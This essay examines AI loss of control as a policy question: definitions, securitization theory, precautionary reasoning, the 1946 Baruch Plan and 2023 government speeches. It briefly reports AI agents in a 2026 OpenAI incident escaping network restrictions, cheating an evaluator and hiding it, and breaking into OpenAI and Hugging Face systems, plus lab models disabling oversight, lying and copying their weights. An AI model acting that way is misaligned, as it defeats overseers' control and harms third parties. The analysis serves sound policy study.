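# AI loss of control as a question of survival: how governments justify precautionary regulation

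## What loss of control means and how a government can argue for acting early

In AI policy, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that control is very hard or impossible to regain. Nobody has recorded a case that severe. Some researchers think it could lead to human extinction, while others find loss of control itself implausible. Since 2023, some governments have called it a threat to human survival and cited that threat as a reason to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) before the evidence is conclusive. Other governments, and sometimes the same ones a year later, have judged slow growth or a rival state's lead in AI to be the greater danger.

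Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry about losing control of AI in the early decades of computing, long before today's systems existed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for emergency planning, reports that Turing's one mention of it cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Officials are used to dangers they can count, such as house fires and road deaths, where last year's figures are a fair guide to next year's. They have no such figures for losses of control over AI, and if the grimmest accounts are right, the first one would leave nobody alive to collect them.

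### The definition and its neighbours

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest thing to an official definition of loss of control. It covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The report is the second edition of a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it, including China, the European Union and Britain but not the United States.

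The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a vaguer phrase, "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording covers a disaster that a government could still reverse at ruinous expense, for example by shutting down networks that hospitals and banks depend on. A government can prepare for that kind of disaster but not for one that nobody can reverse, and the response scheme in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* is based on this distinction.

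Misuse differs from loss of control because the person responsible controls the system and wants the harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice or a state agency uses AI to break into a power company. Accidents are also different. Current systems invent facts, write faulty code and give bad advice, which Bengio and colleagues treat as failures of reliability. They class loss of control as a malfunction too, but it would require a system to get round the people overseeing it and keep doing so while they tried to stop it. Misuse could also lead to loss of control, since somebody might deliberately build or instruct an AI system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that such systems should be free. It would become loss of control once that person could not call the system back either.

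The 2026 edition deals only with what it calls active loss of control, in which systems work against oversight. People might also lose control passively, by handing so many decisions to AI that they no longer really govern. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups the two together. For a legislator they are separate problems, because a duty to test frontier models does little about passive loss of control, which would come from millions of ordinary choices to rely on software.

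Whether loss of control has already happened depends on whose definition is used. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision, on cybersecurity work. The agents got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers were calling the incident the first real-world case of loss of control,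 though the immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI at first saw it mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, ones at odds with their developers' intentions, to solve hard tasks.

The press release for *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as any case where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The events of that summer plausibly meet this definition. They do not meet the Safety Report's, because people stopped the activity and regained control, and the harm was bearable. The definitions differ even though the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs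 the UN panel. A claim about human survival needs the Safety Report's narrower definition. An official who uses the wider one may end up announcing a catastrophe after every serious breach, and the public will listen less each time.

One option is to grade loss of control by severity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves its Level 5 for cases where control is fundamentally compromised, corrective measures do not work, and harm occurs at scale. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If it does, governments would see warning signs, but there might be no single day when the emergency was obvious to everyone.

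### What experts agree on and what they dispute

Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would let such a scenario occur. AI systems would need to be able to undermine control, for example by evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking attempts to stop them. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully. And people would have to deploy them with enough access and permissions to do damage, for instance in a power grid or a cloud computing platform.

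The first edition recorded a broad consensus that the systems of 2025 could not cause a loss of control. The second edition reached the same judgement about current systems but found that the relevant abilities were improving. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what the experimenters presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Agents still failed on long tasks and lost track of their progress, but the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

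All of that evidence is from before December 2025, and some of it is now outdated. The second edition describes rudimentary control-undermining behaviour that researchers had seen in particular laboratory settings. In September 2026, Bengio said of the three conditions that "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory", as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported. People regained control in that incident, so it does not show that any system could have resisted a determined effort to do so. The panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

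Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Sceptics argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find even extinction plausible. The first edition divided opinion into three camps: those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who gave it modest odds but thought it deserved attention because of its severity. The third camp matters a good deal for policy because its members can accept much of what the sceptics say about the odds and still ask for action.

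Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement over loss of control to differing expectations about how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. The risk of losing control depends partly on decisions governments can influence, especially about deployment, so any forecast of it is partly a forecast of policy. Scientists also cannot yet tell regulators when a model is likely enough to undermine control to warrant compulsory safeguards, and the Safety Report describes this threshold as hard to determine.

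### The survival of a state and the survival of humanity

Politicians who call AI a threat to survival often do not say whose survival they mean. A state can cease to exist through conquest or collapse while most of its people live on. AI researchers use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

The constitutional scholar Ackerman (2004) wrote in *The Emergency Constitution* that the paradigm case for emergency powers has been an imminent threat to the state's existence, which requires giving the executive extraordinary powers. Writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he thought that terrorism did not meet this test, but that it could cause short-term panic and so called for effective short-term measures to reassure the public. Loss of control also fits the traditional test awkwardly, because its date is unknown,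 which makes "imminent" hard to defend, and because it endangers more than any one state.

Officials can also favor opposite policies depending on which kind of survival they want to protect. Suppose a country is considering a one-year halt to the training of more capable models while a hostile rival carries on. With invented figures, the halt lowers the chance that AI wipes out humanity from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, because one of the two competitors has stopped. It also raises the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage and dismantles the country from 5 percent to 15 percent. An official responsible for the survival of the state adds the two risks, since the state would not survive human extinction either. The total rises from 7 percent to 16.5 percent, so the official rejects the halt. An official who cares only about the survival of humanity accepts it because the risk of extinction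 falls. Both reason correctly from their different goals. The first official's reasoning underlies what may be called the race framing, which presents the loss of AI leadership to a rival as the main danger to national security.

### How a danger becomes a matter of survival

A minister cannot act on either claim unless other people accept it. Scholars of international relations use the term securitization for the process in which somebody declares an issue an existential threat and an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. The standard account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the leading text of the Copenhagen School.

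The process starts with a speaker. Anyone can try, but a head of government or an intelligence chief has more authority and will be more persuasive than a computer scientist with the same message. The speaker names a threat and something it endangers, which the theory calls the referent object. That might be the state, a nation's identity or an economy. The speaker then claims that the referent object will not survive unless somebody acts now. This claim distinguishes the statement from an ordinary warning and puts the issue ahead of everything else on the agenda.

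This is only an attempt until an audience agrees, and which audience must agree depends on what the speaker wants. A prime minister who wants emergency legislation needs a parliament, while one who wants inspectors inside AI companies may need officials and technical experts more than voters. If the audience agrees, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as ruling by decree, imposing secrecy or suspending normal procedure. For AI, these might include ordering a training run to stop without a prior hearing, or seizing a data centre.

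On this account, a threat need not be real to be securitized. Governments have adopted emergency powers against terrorism but not against road traffic, which kills far more people. Many theorists regard securitization as harmful because it can shut down the scrutiny that would expose a bad claim. Other scholars, many of them associated with the Paris School, have pointed out that security policy also grows through routine surveillance and paperwork, without anybody declaring an emergency. Compulsory model tests and incident reports look more like these routine measures than like emergency powers, even when the minister who introduces them talks about extinction.

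For most of its history, securitization theory dealt with what *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) calls the middle level of world politics, where collective units, often states, form friendships and enmities with one another. The paper uses "macrosecuritization" for securitization above that level and "security constellation" for a pattern of securitizations that affect each other. The Cold War is the usual example of macrosecuritization. Each side claimed to be defending something bigger than any one country, and dozens of local conflicts became part of the larger one. When the danger is loss of control over AI, the referent object is humanity as a whole.

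A government that speaks for humanity must persuade foreign governments as well as its own parliament, because its claim calls for measures everywhere. Foreign governments are harder to persuade because they have survival claims of their own, including the race framing, which competes for the same audience. Even if every state agreed, there is no world executive to take the exceptional measures, so states would have to act individually or by treaty. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took a small step in this direction when it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but the panel cannot commit any state, and its brief contains no recommendations.

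### Precaution, cost-benefit analysis and maximin

Securitization explains why an audience accepts a measure, but it gives no reason to think the measure is right. To justify the measure, a government needs an argument about acting under uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty it faces the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 gives a bleaker version, in which the evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act on it.

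Governments usually justify acting early by appealing to the precautionary principle. In its weak form, lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay measures against serious harm. Governments are not obliged to act, and they can still decide that a measure costs too much. In its strong form, the state must restrict an activity that might cause serious harm until the people who want to carry it on have shown that it is safe. Treaties and courts have mostly kept closer to the weak form, and this body of law was well developed before anyone applied it to AI.

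Under the weak form, a government could justify incident reporting or outside tests of frontier models on the evidence it already has. The strong form would require a developer to show that a new model could not escape control. No developer could show this today, because scientists do not yet know how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. The strong form would therefore amount to a ban for now.

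The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that the strong form of the precautionary principle contradicts itself. Restrictions carry risks of their own, so a rule against anything that might do grave harm forbids the restriction along with the activity. A ban on AI, for example, might delay medical treatments or leave a country vulnerable to a rival. A defender can answer that a country can make up lost growth later, while extinction is irreversible. That is a fair reply about growth, but a weaker one about patients who would die in the meantime.

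Cost-benefit analysis avoids burdens of proof and asks for numbers. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without a measure, *q* the chance with it, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

If a rule costs £10 billion and officials value the loss at £100 trillion, the rule pays for itself once it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in ten thousand. Officials need to know only how far the rule would change *p*, not *p* itself, but they rarely know either. The larger they make *L*, the smaller the change needed to justify a rule, until almost any measure passes, even one that would barely reduce the risk. Economists have tried to constrain such estimates by including growth and extinction risk in a single calculation, but their results differ widely.

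Maximin does not use probabilities. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

| | AI stays controllable | AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Permit development | Fast growth | Possible extinction |
| Restrict development | Slower growth | Slower growth, because nobody has built the dangerous system |

The worst outcome in the first row is extinction and the worst in the second is slower growth, so restriction is the maximin choice even if the chance of extinction is one in a billion. Critics of the rule find that absurd. John Rawls, the philosopher who made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it suitable only when the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and could face a hardly acceptable outcome under the other options. AI arguably meets the first and last conditions, but the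 second is doubtful, since a poor country may care a great deal about faster growth.

The table is also flawed because it assumes that restriction works. If a foreign developer builds the dangerous system anyway, the bottom right cell becomes "slower growth and possible extinction", and restriction has the worse of the two worst cases. Maximin then favours permitting development, or at best favours neither option. Maximin looks like the rule most favourable to precaution, but its support for restriction depends entirely on what other countries do.

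### Four questions for any justification

Whichever rule a government prefers, it has to say how bad the outcome would be. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes in a footnote that even an irreversible loss of control need not lead to extinction or catastrophe, though it would probably leave people with a permanently worse future. A minister who talks only of extinction is therefore making the case that is hardest to defend. A future that was drastically and permanently worse would also count as an existential risk, even if humanity survived.

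A government also has to say how likely the outcome is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates severity from likelihood and argues that an improbable event can be just as worrying as a probable one if it is severe enough. That is correct, but a finance ministry needs at least a range of probabilities to decide whether AI should come before pandemics or nuclear war. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel's brief puts a probability on a severe loss of control, so a government that gives one must defend it as its own judgement.

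The burden of the measure is easier to estimate, at least when the measure is modest. Incident reporting takes up staff time. Keeping AI out of critical systems may mean giving up some of its benefits, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and a halt to frontier development would be a far greater burden than either. Emergency powers also weaken the checks that would reveal a mistake, a harm that economic estimates leave out. The greater these burdens are, the less a government can rest its case on the weak form of precaution alone.

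A government arguing for early action also has to consider whether acting alone would help. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that AI failures can cross company and national borders, and that no single country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A national law can bind developers and users within the country's reach, but its borders would not contain a system that escaped control abroad. A state that hosts leading developers could change global risk directly through domestic rules. A state with few of them has to show that its law would influence other states, through its market size, its example or a treaty that makes its own restraint conditional on theirs.

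## How states justified precaution before AI, 1945 to 2022

Governments claimed that a new technology threatened human survival, and proposed exceptional measures against it, long before anyone made that claim about AI. Their most ambitious proposal, on atomic energy in 1946, failed. Another kind of precaution developed later in environmental and food law, where officials had to defend restrictions on particular products in court.

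### The attempt to put atomic energy under international control

Some scientists worried about an atomic arms race before anyone had built a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the problem with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written to draw lessons for AI. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the idea of international control spread well beyond scientists, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission to study it.

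Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee to prepare the American position. Its members included General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project. The committee asked a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator, for a plan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer sat on the board, and the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, credits him with the idea of controlling uranium at the mine and releasing small amounts for peaceful use.

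*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The consultants acknowledged that the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would lose nearly every advantage it had in the field once the plan was in full operation. They argued that the monopoly would end anyway and that their plan would only hasten its end.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, presented a revised version on June 14, 1946. In the speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates that "We must elect World Peace or World Destruction" and that they represented the peoples of the world as well as their governments. In securitization theory's terms, humanity was the referent object, and the exceptional measure was an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license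 and inspect the rest. Only the authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to know more than any national laboratory, because inspectors who had fallen behind would not recognise misuse. Its monopoly would also simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant run by someone else would be a violation, whatever its owners said they intended.

Baruch also insisted on punishing states that broke their promises on atomic weapons. The UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto penalties, and he wanted no veto in these cases. He argued that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

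The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed as much about the order of the steps as about the veto, because each wanted the other to bear the risk of being cheated. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only once the controls were working and the penalties were in place. Before then, the authority would start surveying uranium deposits everywhere, including in the Soviet Union. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a plan to ban the weapons first and set up controls afterward.

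Soviet cables from Stalin's personal files show how Moscow responded to the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American atomic monopoly. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned him that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose any verification, so in November 1946 Molotov proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin approved. Holloway does not think this shows that either man wanted an agreement. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan.

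The commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none on December 31, 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had understood that Truman would not give up his.

Washington was hardly more willing. American troops were going home while Soviet troops stayed in Europe, and a history by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, attributes the US refusal to surrender the bomb without adequate controls to that imbalance. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. Baruch was appealing for human survival at about the time his own government stopped expecting the appeal to succeed.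 Each government could believe that atomic war would be ruinous and still see the other's weapons as the more immediate danger.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) puts more weight on doubts about the threat itself. A summary for a general audience, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes Truman as only half persuaded of the case for international control and Stalin as apparently never having considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had come to rely on the weapons, and giving them up had become very hard. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. It resembles the evidence dilemma in AI policy, but adds that delay makes a technology harder to remove as well as more dangerous.

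Zaidi and Dafoe say that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure of 1946. They also warn that it is a single case and an imperfect guide to AI. States owned nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies develop most AI and sell it around the world. Inspectors can detect a nuclear test more easily than a training run. A country gains little from more warheads once it can retaliate after an attack, and nobody knows of a similar limit for AI. The delegates of 1946 had also seen what the weapon did to two cities. These differences make AI look harder to control, though Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than Truman and Stalin had, and that their interests were less directly opposed.

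### Nathan Sears on why states fail to act for humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears looked for a pattern across ten dangers that someone had presented as a threat to all humanity, in a doctoral dissertation defended in Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023). The dissertation examines what Sears called macrosecuritization failure, in which a speaker with a reasonable claim to be heard declares a threat to humanity and proposes a way to avert it, but states do too little to reduce the danger.

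Sears used historical comparison, studying three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. According to the abstract, reproduced on a memorial page titled *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, three factors decide which story about security prevails among the great powers: the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups that press security claims on the state, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. When these favour a story about protecting the nation, leaders fear the rival more than the common danger. Sears concluded that consensus or rivalry among the great powers was the main factor in success or failure, since no world authority can act for humanity in their place.

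Sears counted the cases of nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter as at least partial successes. The failures were international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign over a climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to a colleague in the field, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention can count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also suggests that the limits on anti-missile systems were an excellent example of great-power cooperation. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, a 2024 article on nuclear weapons and climate change, is harsher than Sears, finding that no attempt to macrosecuritize either has succeeded.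 These verdicts depend largely on how large a response one thinks the danger required.

Rivalry also cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in the middle of the Cold War. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal. If rivals cooperate most easily over weapons they can do without, AI is a poor candidate for cooperation, since both the United States and China expect military and economic advantages from it. Sears's verdict on AI is the weakest evidence of the ten, because the dissertation was complete before any major government had seriously taken up the extinction warning.

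*Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) extends the argument to disarmament and adds that nuclear powers keep their weapons partly for ontological security, a stable sense of who they are. If the same is true of AI, a country that sees itself as the world's technological leader may resist limits even when its generals could accept them.

### Precaution in European law

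Environmental lawyers developed a more modest form of precaution that did not depend on declaring an emergency. Governments adopted the weak form of the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the non-binding 1992 Rio Declaration, limiting it to cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The European Union put the precautionary principle into its treaties that year but did not define it.

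The European Commission supplied much of the missing detail in its *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* of February 2000. Officials may invoke the principle only when they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has left the risk uncertain. The measure they choose must be proportionate to the level of protection they want, must not discriminate, and must be consistent with their measures against similar risks. They must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. They may also require someone, often the company that wants to sell the product, to produce the missing evidence.

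A halt to the training of frontier models could meet some of these conditions. It would have to be provisional, and governments could require developers to pay for research that might allow the halt to end. Consistency would be harder to show, because officials have not handled a similar risk. The Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, though it warned that a ban would often be disproportionate.

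Judges tested these ideas in a case about animal feed. Pfizer sold virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make livestock grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned this use, fearing that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer argued that the Council had misjudged the science and misapplied the precautionary principle. The EU's Court of First Instance rejected every claim, according to the UN Environment Programme's case record (UNEP 2002). The Court of Justice of the European Union announced the result in a press release on September 11, 2002, together with that of a parallel challenge by the company Alpharma.

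Pfizer lost, but the court's reasoning also limits regulators. According to the case note *Precautionary Principle*, officials can act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but they need a risk assessment that considers the probability and severity of the harm. They cannot act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" that rests on unverified conjecture.

Whether a loss-of-control claim would pass this test depends on how much it asserts. A regulator could readily use laboratory experiments and the OpenAI incident of summer 2026 to show that AI agents sometimes evade oversight. A regulator who claimed that people might one day fail to regain control would be extrapolating from that evidence. The Council also extrapolated, since it had good evidence of resistance in animals but disputed evidence about its transfer to people. However, doctors had already seen infections become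 resistant to other drugs, while nobody has seen a severe loss of control.

The claim that AI will cause human extinction is easier to challenge. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) critically re-examines two prominent warnings and traces them to an argument that moves from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. A court that wanted scientific support for every step would probably reject the argument before reaching the last one. A regulator could avoid this problem by citing only the better-documented danger of agents that evade their overseers, but that harm is smaller, so proportionality would allow only a milder measure. The regulator could then easily defend requiring incident reports and outside tests, but would find it very hard to defend a ban on frontier training.

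A measure can pass the test without an agreed probability of harm. Officials must assess how probable the harm is, but they need not express this as a number. A measure can also pass when experts disagree, since the Council won after departing from its own committee's opinion. The judgment applies only to EU measures, but any government could use the same test to show that it is doing more than speculating.

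### Sunstein's objection and the conditions for maximin

Courts decide whether officials may take a precaution, but officials still have to decide whether they should. Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle cannot guide that decision because it contradicts itself. In one of his examples, a country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A strict rule against serious risk would therefore forbid both closing the plants and keeping them open.

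Sunstein argued that the rule appeals to people because they focus on dangers that come easily to mind, often ignoring how improbable those dangers are. The rule seems to favor one course of action only because they have overlooked the risks of that course. With AI, a vivid story of extinction could lead people to overlook patients who would wait longer for a treatment, while one about a hostile rival could lead them to overlook the risk of losing control.

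Though he criticised the precautionary principle, Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that special precautions make sense against catastrophic worst cases, even when regulators cannot estimate their likelihood. People tend to underrate very large, improbable losses, and politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. For irreversible harms, he borrowed the idea of an option from finance. A government that does not yet know how grave a danger is can spend money now to keep the ability to prevent it later. For AI, this reasoning would favour spending on ways to detect and shut down dangerous systems over an immediate ban, though these would not help if the danger arrived before anyone used them.

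The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered the charge of contradiction in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by narrowing the rule. He treated precaution as a form of maximin, kept Rawls's three conditions on probabilities, gains and unacceptable outcomes, and added that the outcomes must be realistic. Without that requirement, anyone could defeat a precaution by imagining that the precaution itself leads to catastrophe, an objection Neil Manson had raised in 2002.

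AI arguably meets the condition that the probabilities be unknown, though precaution may not require it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known, and argues that this is a better basis for precaution than not knowing them.

Whether the condition about gains is met depends on how long a restriction would last. A permanent ban would give up benefits that few governments regard as minor, but a pause of a few years would only delay them, and a rich country could more plausibly claim to care little about the delay.

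Extinction is unacceptable, but maximin supports restrictions on that ground only if the restrictions carry no unacceptable outcome of their own. In 1946, Stalin saw international control of atomic energy as permanent inferiority to an armed rival. A government that fears the same inferiority to China or the United States today will find an intolerable outcome whether or not it accepts restrictions, so maximin will not require it to accept them.

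Experts have not settled whether extinction through AI is a realistic outcome. Gardiner's requirement serves much the same purpose as the Pfizer court's ban on conjecture, and neither specifies how much evidence makes a conceivable disaster credible. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion was close to pure theory when he published it in 1965. Recent experiments and incidents have made loss of control more credible than it was then, but they have done less to make extinction credible.

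Critics have objected that too few choices satisfy all of Gardiner's conditions for the rule to do what most advocates of precaution want. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that precaution has a single core. It instead offers several practices from navigation, which it argues cannot be ranked as stronger or weaker. On that view, a government would not have to decide how strong a precautionary principle it accepts before combining testing, incident reports and reserve powers to stop a system.

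### Britain's 2021 strategy

The British government officially mentioned the long-term danger before most other governments did. In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, it said that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks but would pursue aims they had not intended. The passage appears in a section on risk and long-term development, but most of the strategy is about investment, skills, computing power and the spread of AI through the economy.

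Ministers promised that the Office for AI, a small government unit, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, including a review of the government's own technical expertise. They placed no new duty on developers. The only compulsory power they mentioned in this context came from the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers stop buyers who might threaten Britain from acquiring sensitive companies and technology.

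## 2023 and 2024: governments take up the extinction warning

Two years after Britain's strategy, political leaders were quoting a warning of human extinction in formal speeches. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, had published the one-sentence warning on May 30, 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the web forum LessWrong, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but no executives from Meta did.

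The sentence doesn't explain how extinction would happen or propose any measure against it. This made it easy to sign, because people who feared engineered viruses and people who feared losing control of AI could both agree with it. The announcement expressed hope that the statement would bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. Within five months the UN Secretary-General, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had all taken up the warning.

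### Three speeches and their hedges

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on July 18, 2023, at Britain's initiative. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres said that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that governments would be failing present and future generations if they did nothing about them. But he spent much more of the speech on nearer dangers, including biased systems, authoritarian surveillance, disinformation, and cyberattacks already hitting infrastructure and the UN's peacekeeping operations.

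Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models, among them the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which only assesses research. A body like the IAEA would intrude on states far more than one like the IPCC, and he did not choose between them. He pointed out that powerful AI models were already public and that, unlike nuclear material, they could be moved around the world almost without trace.

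Ursula von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament on September 13. She did not say how likely extinction was or mention that many experts doubted it. She warned of "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly" and said Europe should finish the AI Act, help set up a global scientific panel like the IPCC, and open its supercomputers to start-ups that wanted to train models. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the warning gave her a reason to hurry a law that already had other justifications. Opening the supercomputers would help more companies build AI, which makes sense as a response to extinction risk only if one assumes that European developers would be safer than others.

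Prime Minister Rishi Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, was more explicit about the mechanism and also hedged more. At the Royal Society on October 26, he said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity "could lose control of AI completely", through superintelligence. He also quoted the extinction statement, but said that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

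Sunak argued that "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", the consequences would be incredibly serious if they materialised, and that leaders had to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning them. This is the weak form of the precautionary principle, and he attached no probability to the risks. The argument justified some action, and he chose research. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", he said, because Britain should presume in favour of innovation and nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

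The argument that governments should not regulate what they do not yet understand is weaker than it sounds, because officials who lack that understanding also cannot judge whether the technology is safe without regulation. Sunak proposed to gain the understanding first, but in the speech he did not say what finding would lead him to legislate or by when he would decide.

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to gain that understanding, and called it the first of its kind in the world. It grew out of a taskforce on which the government had already spent £100 million. The institute would test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", because Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework". But he gave it no power to demand access to models and relied on the access that companies had granted voluntarily. In the same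 speech he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and another £100 million for using AI against incurable diseases.

All three leaders named humanity as the thing in danger, which is how macrosecuritization begins, but none asked an audience to accept an exceptional measure. They also relied heavily on statements by developers and scientists. Expert warnings are a good reason to investigate a danger, but the court in the Pfizer case required a scientific assessment of the risk before officials restricted anything. Sunak came closest to providing one, since his government published an analysis of AI risks that day, including an assessment by the intelligence services.

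### Bletchley and Seoul

Sunak had invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park even though he expected objections at home. On November 1, 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration. Both the United States and China supported it, two weeks after China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative. The other supporters included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia.

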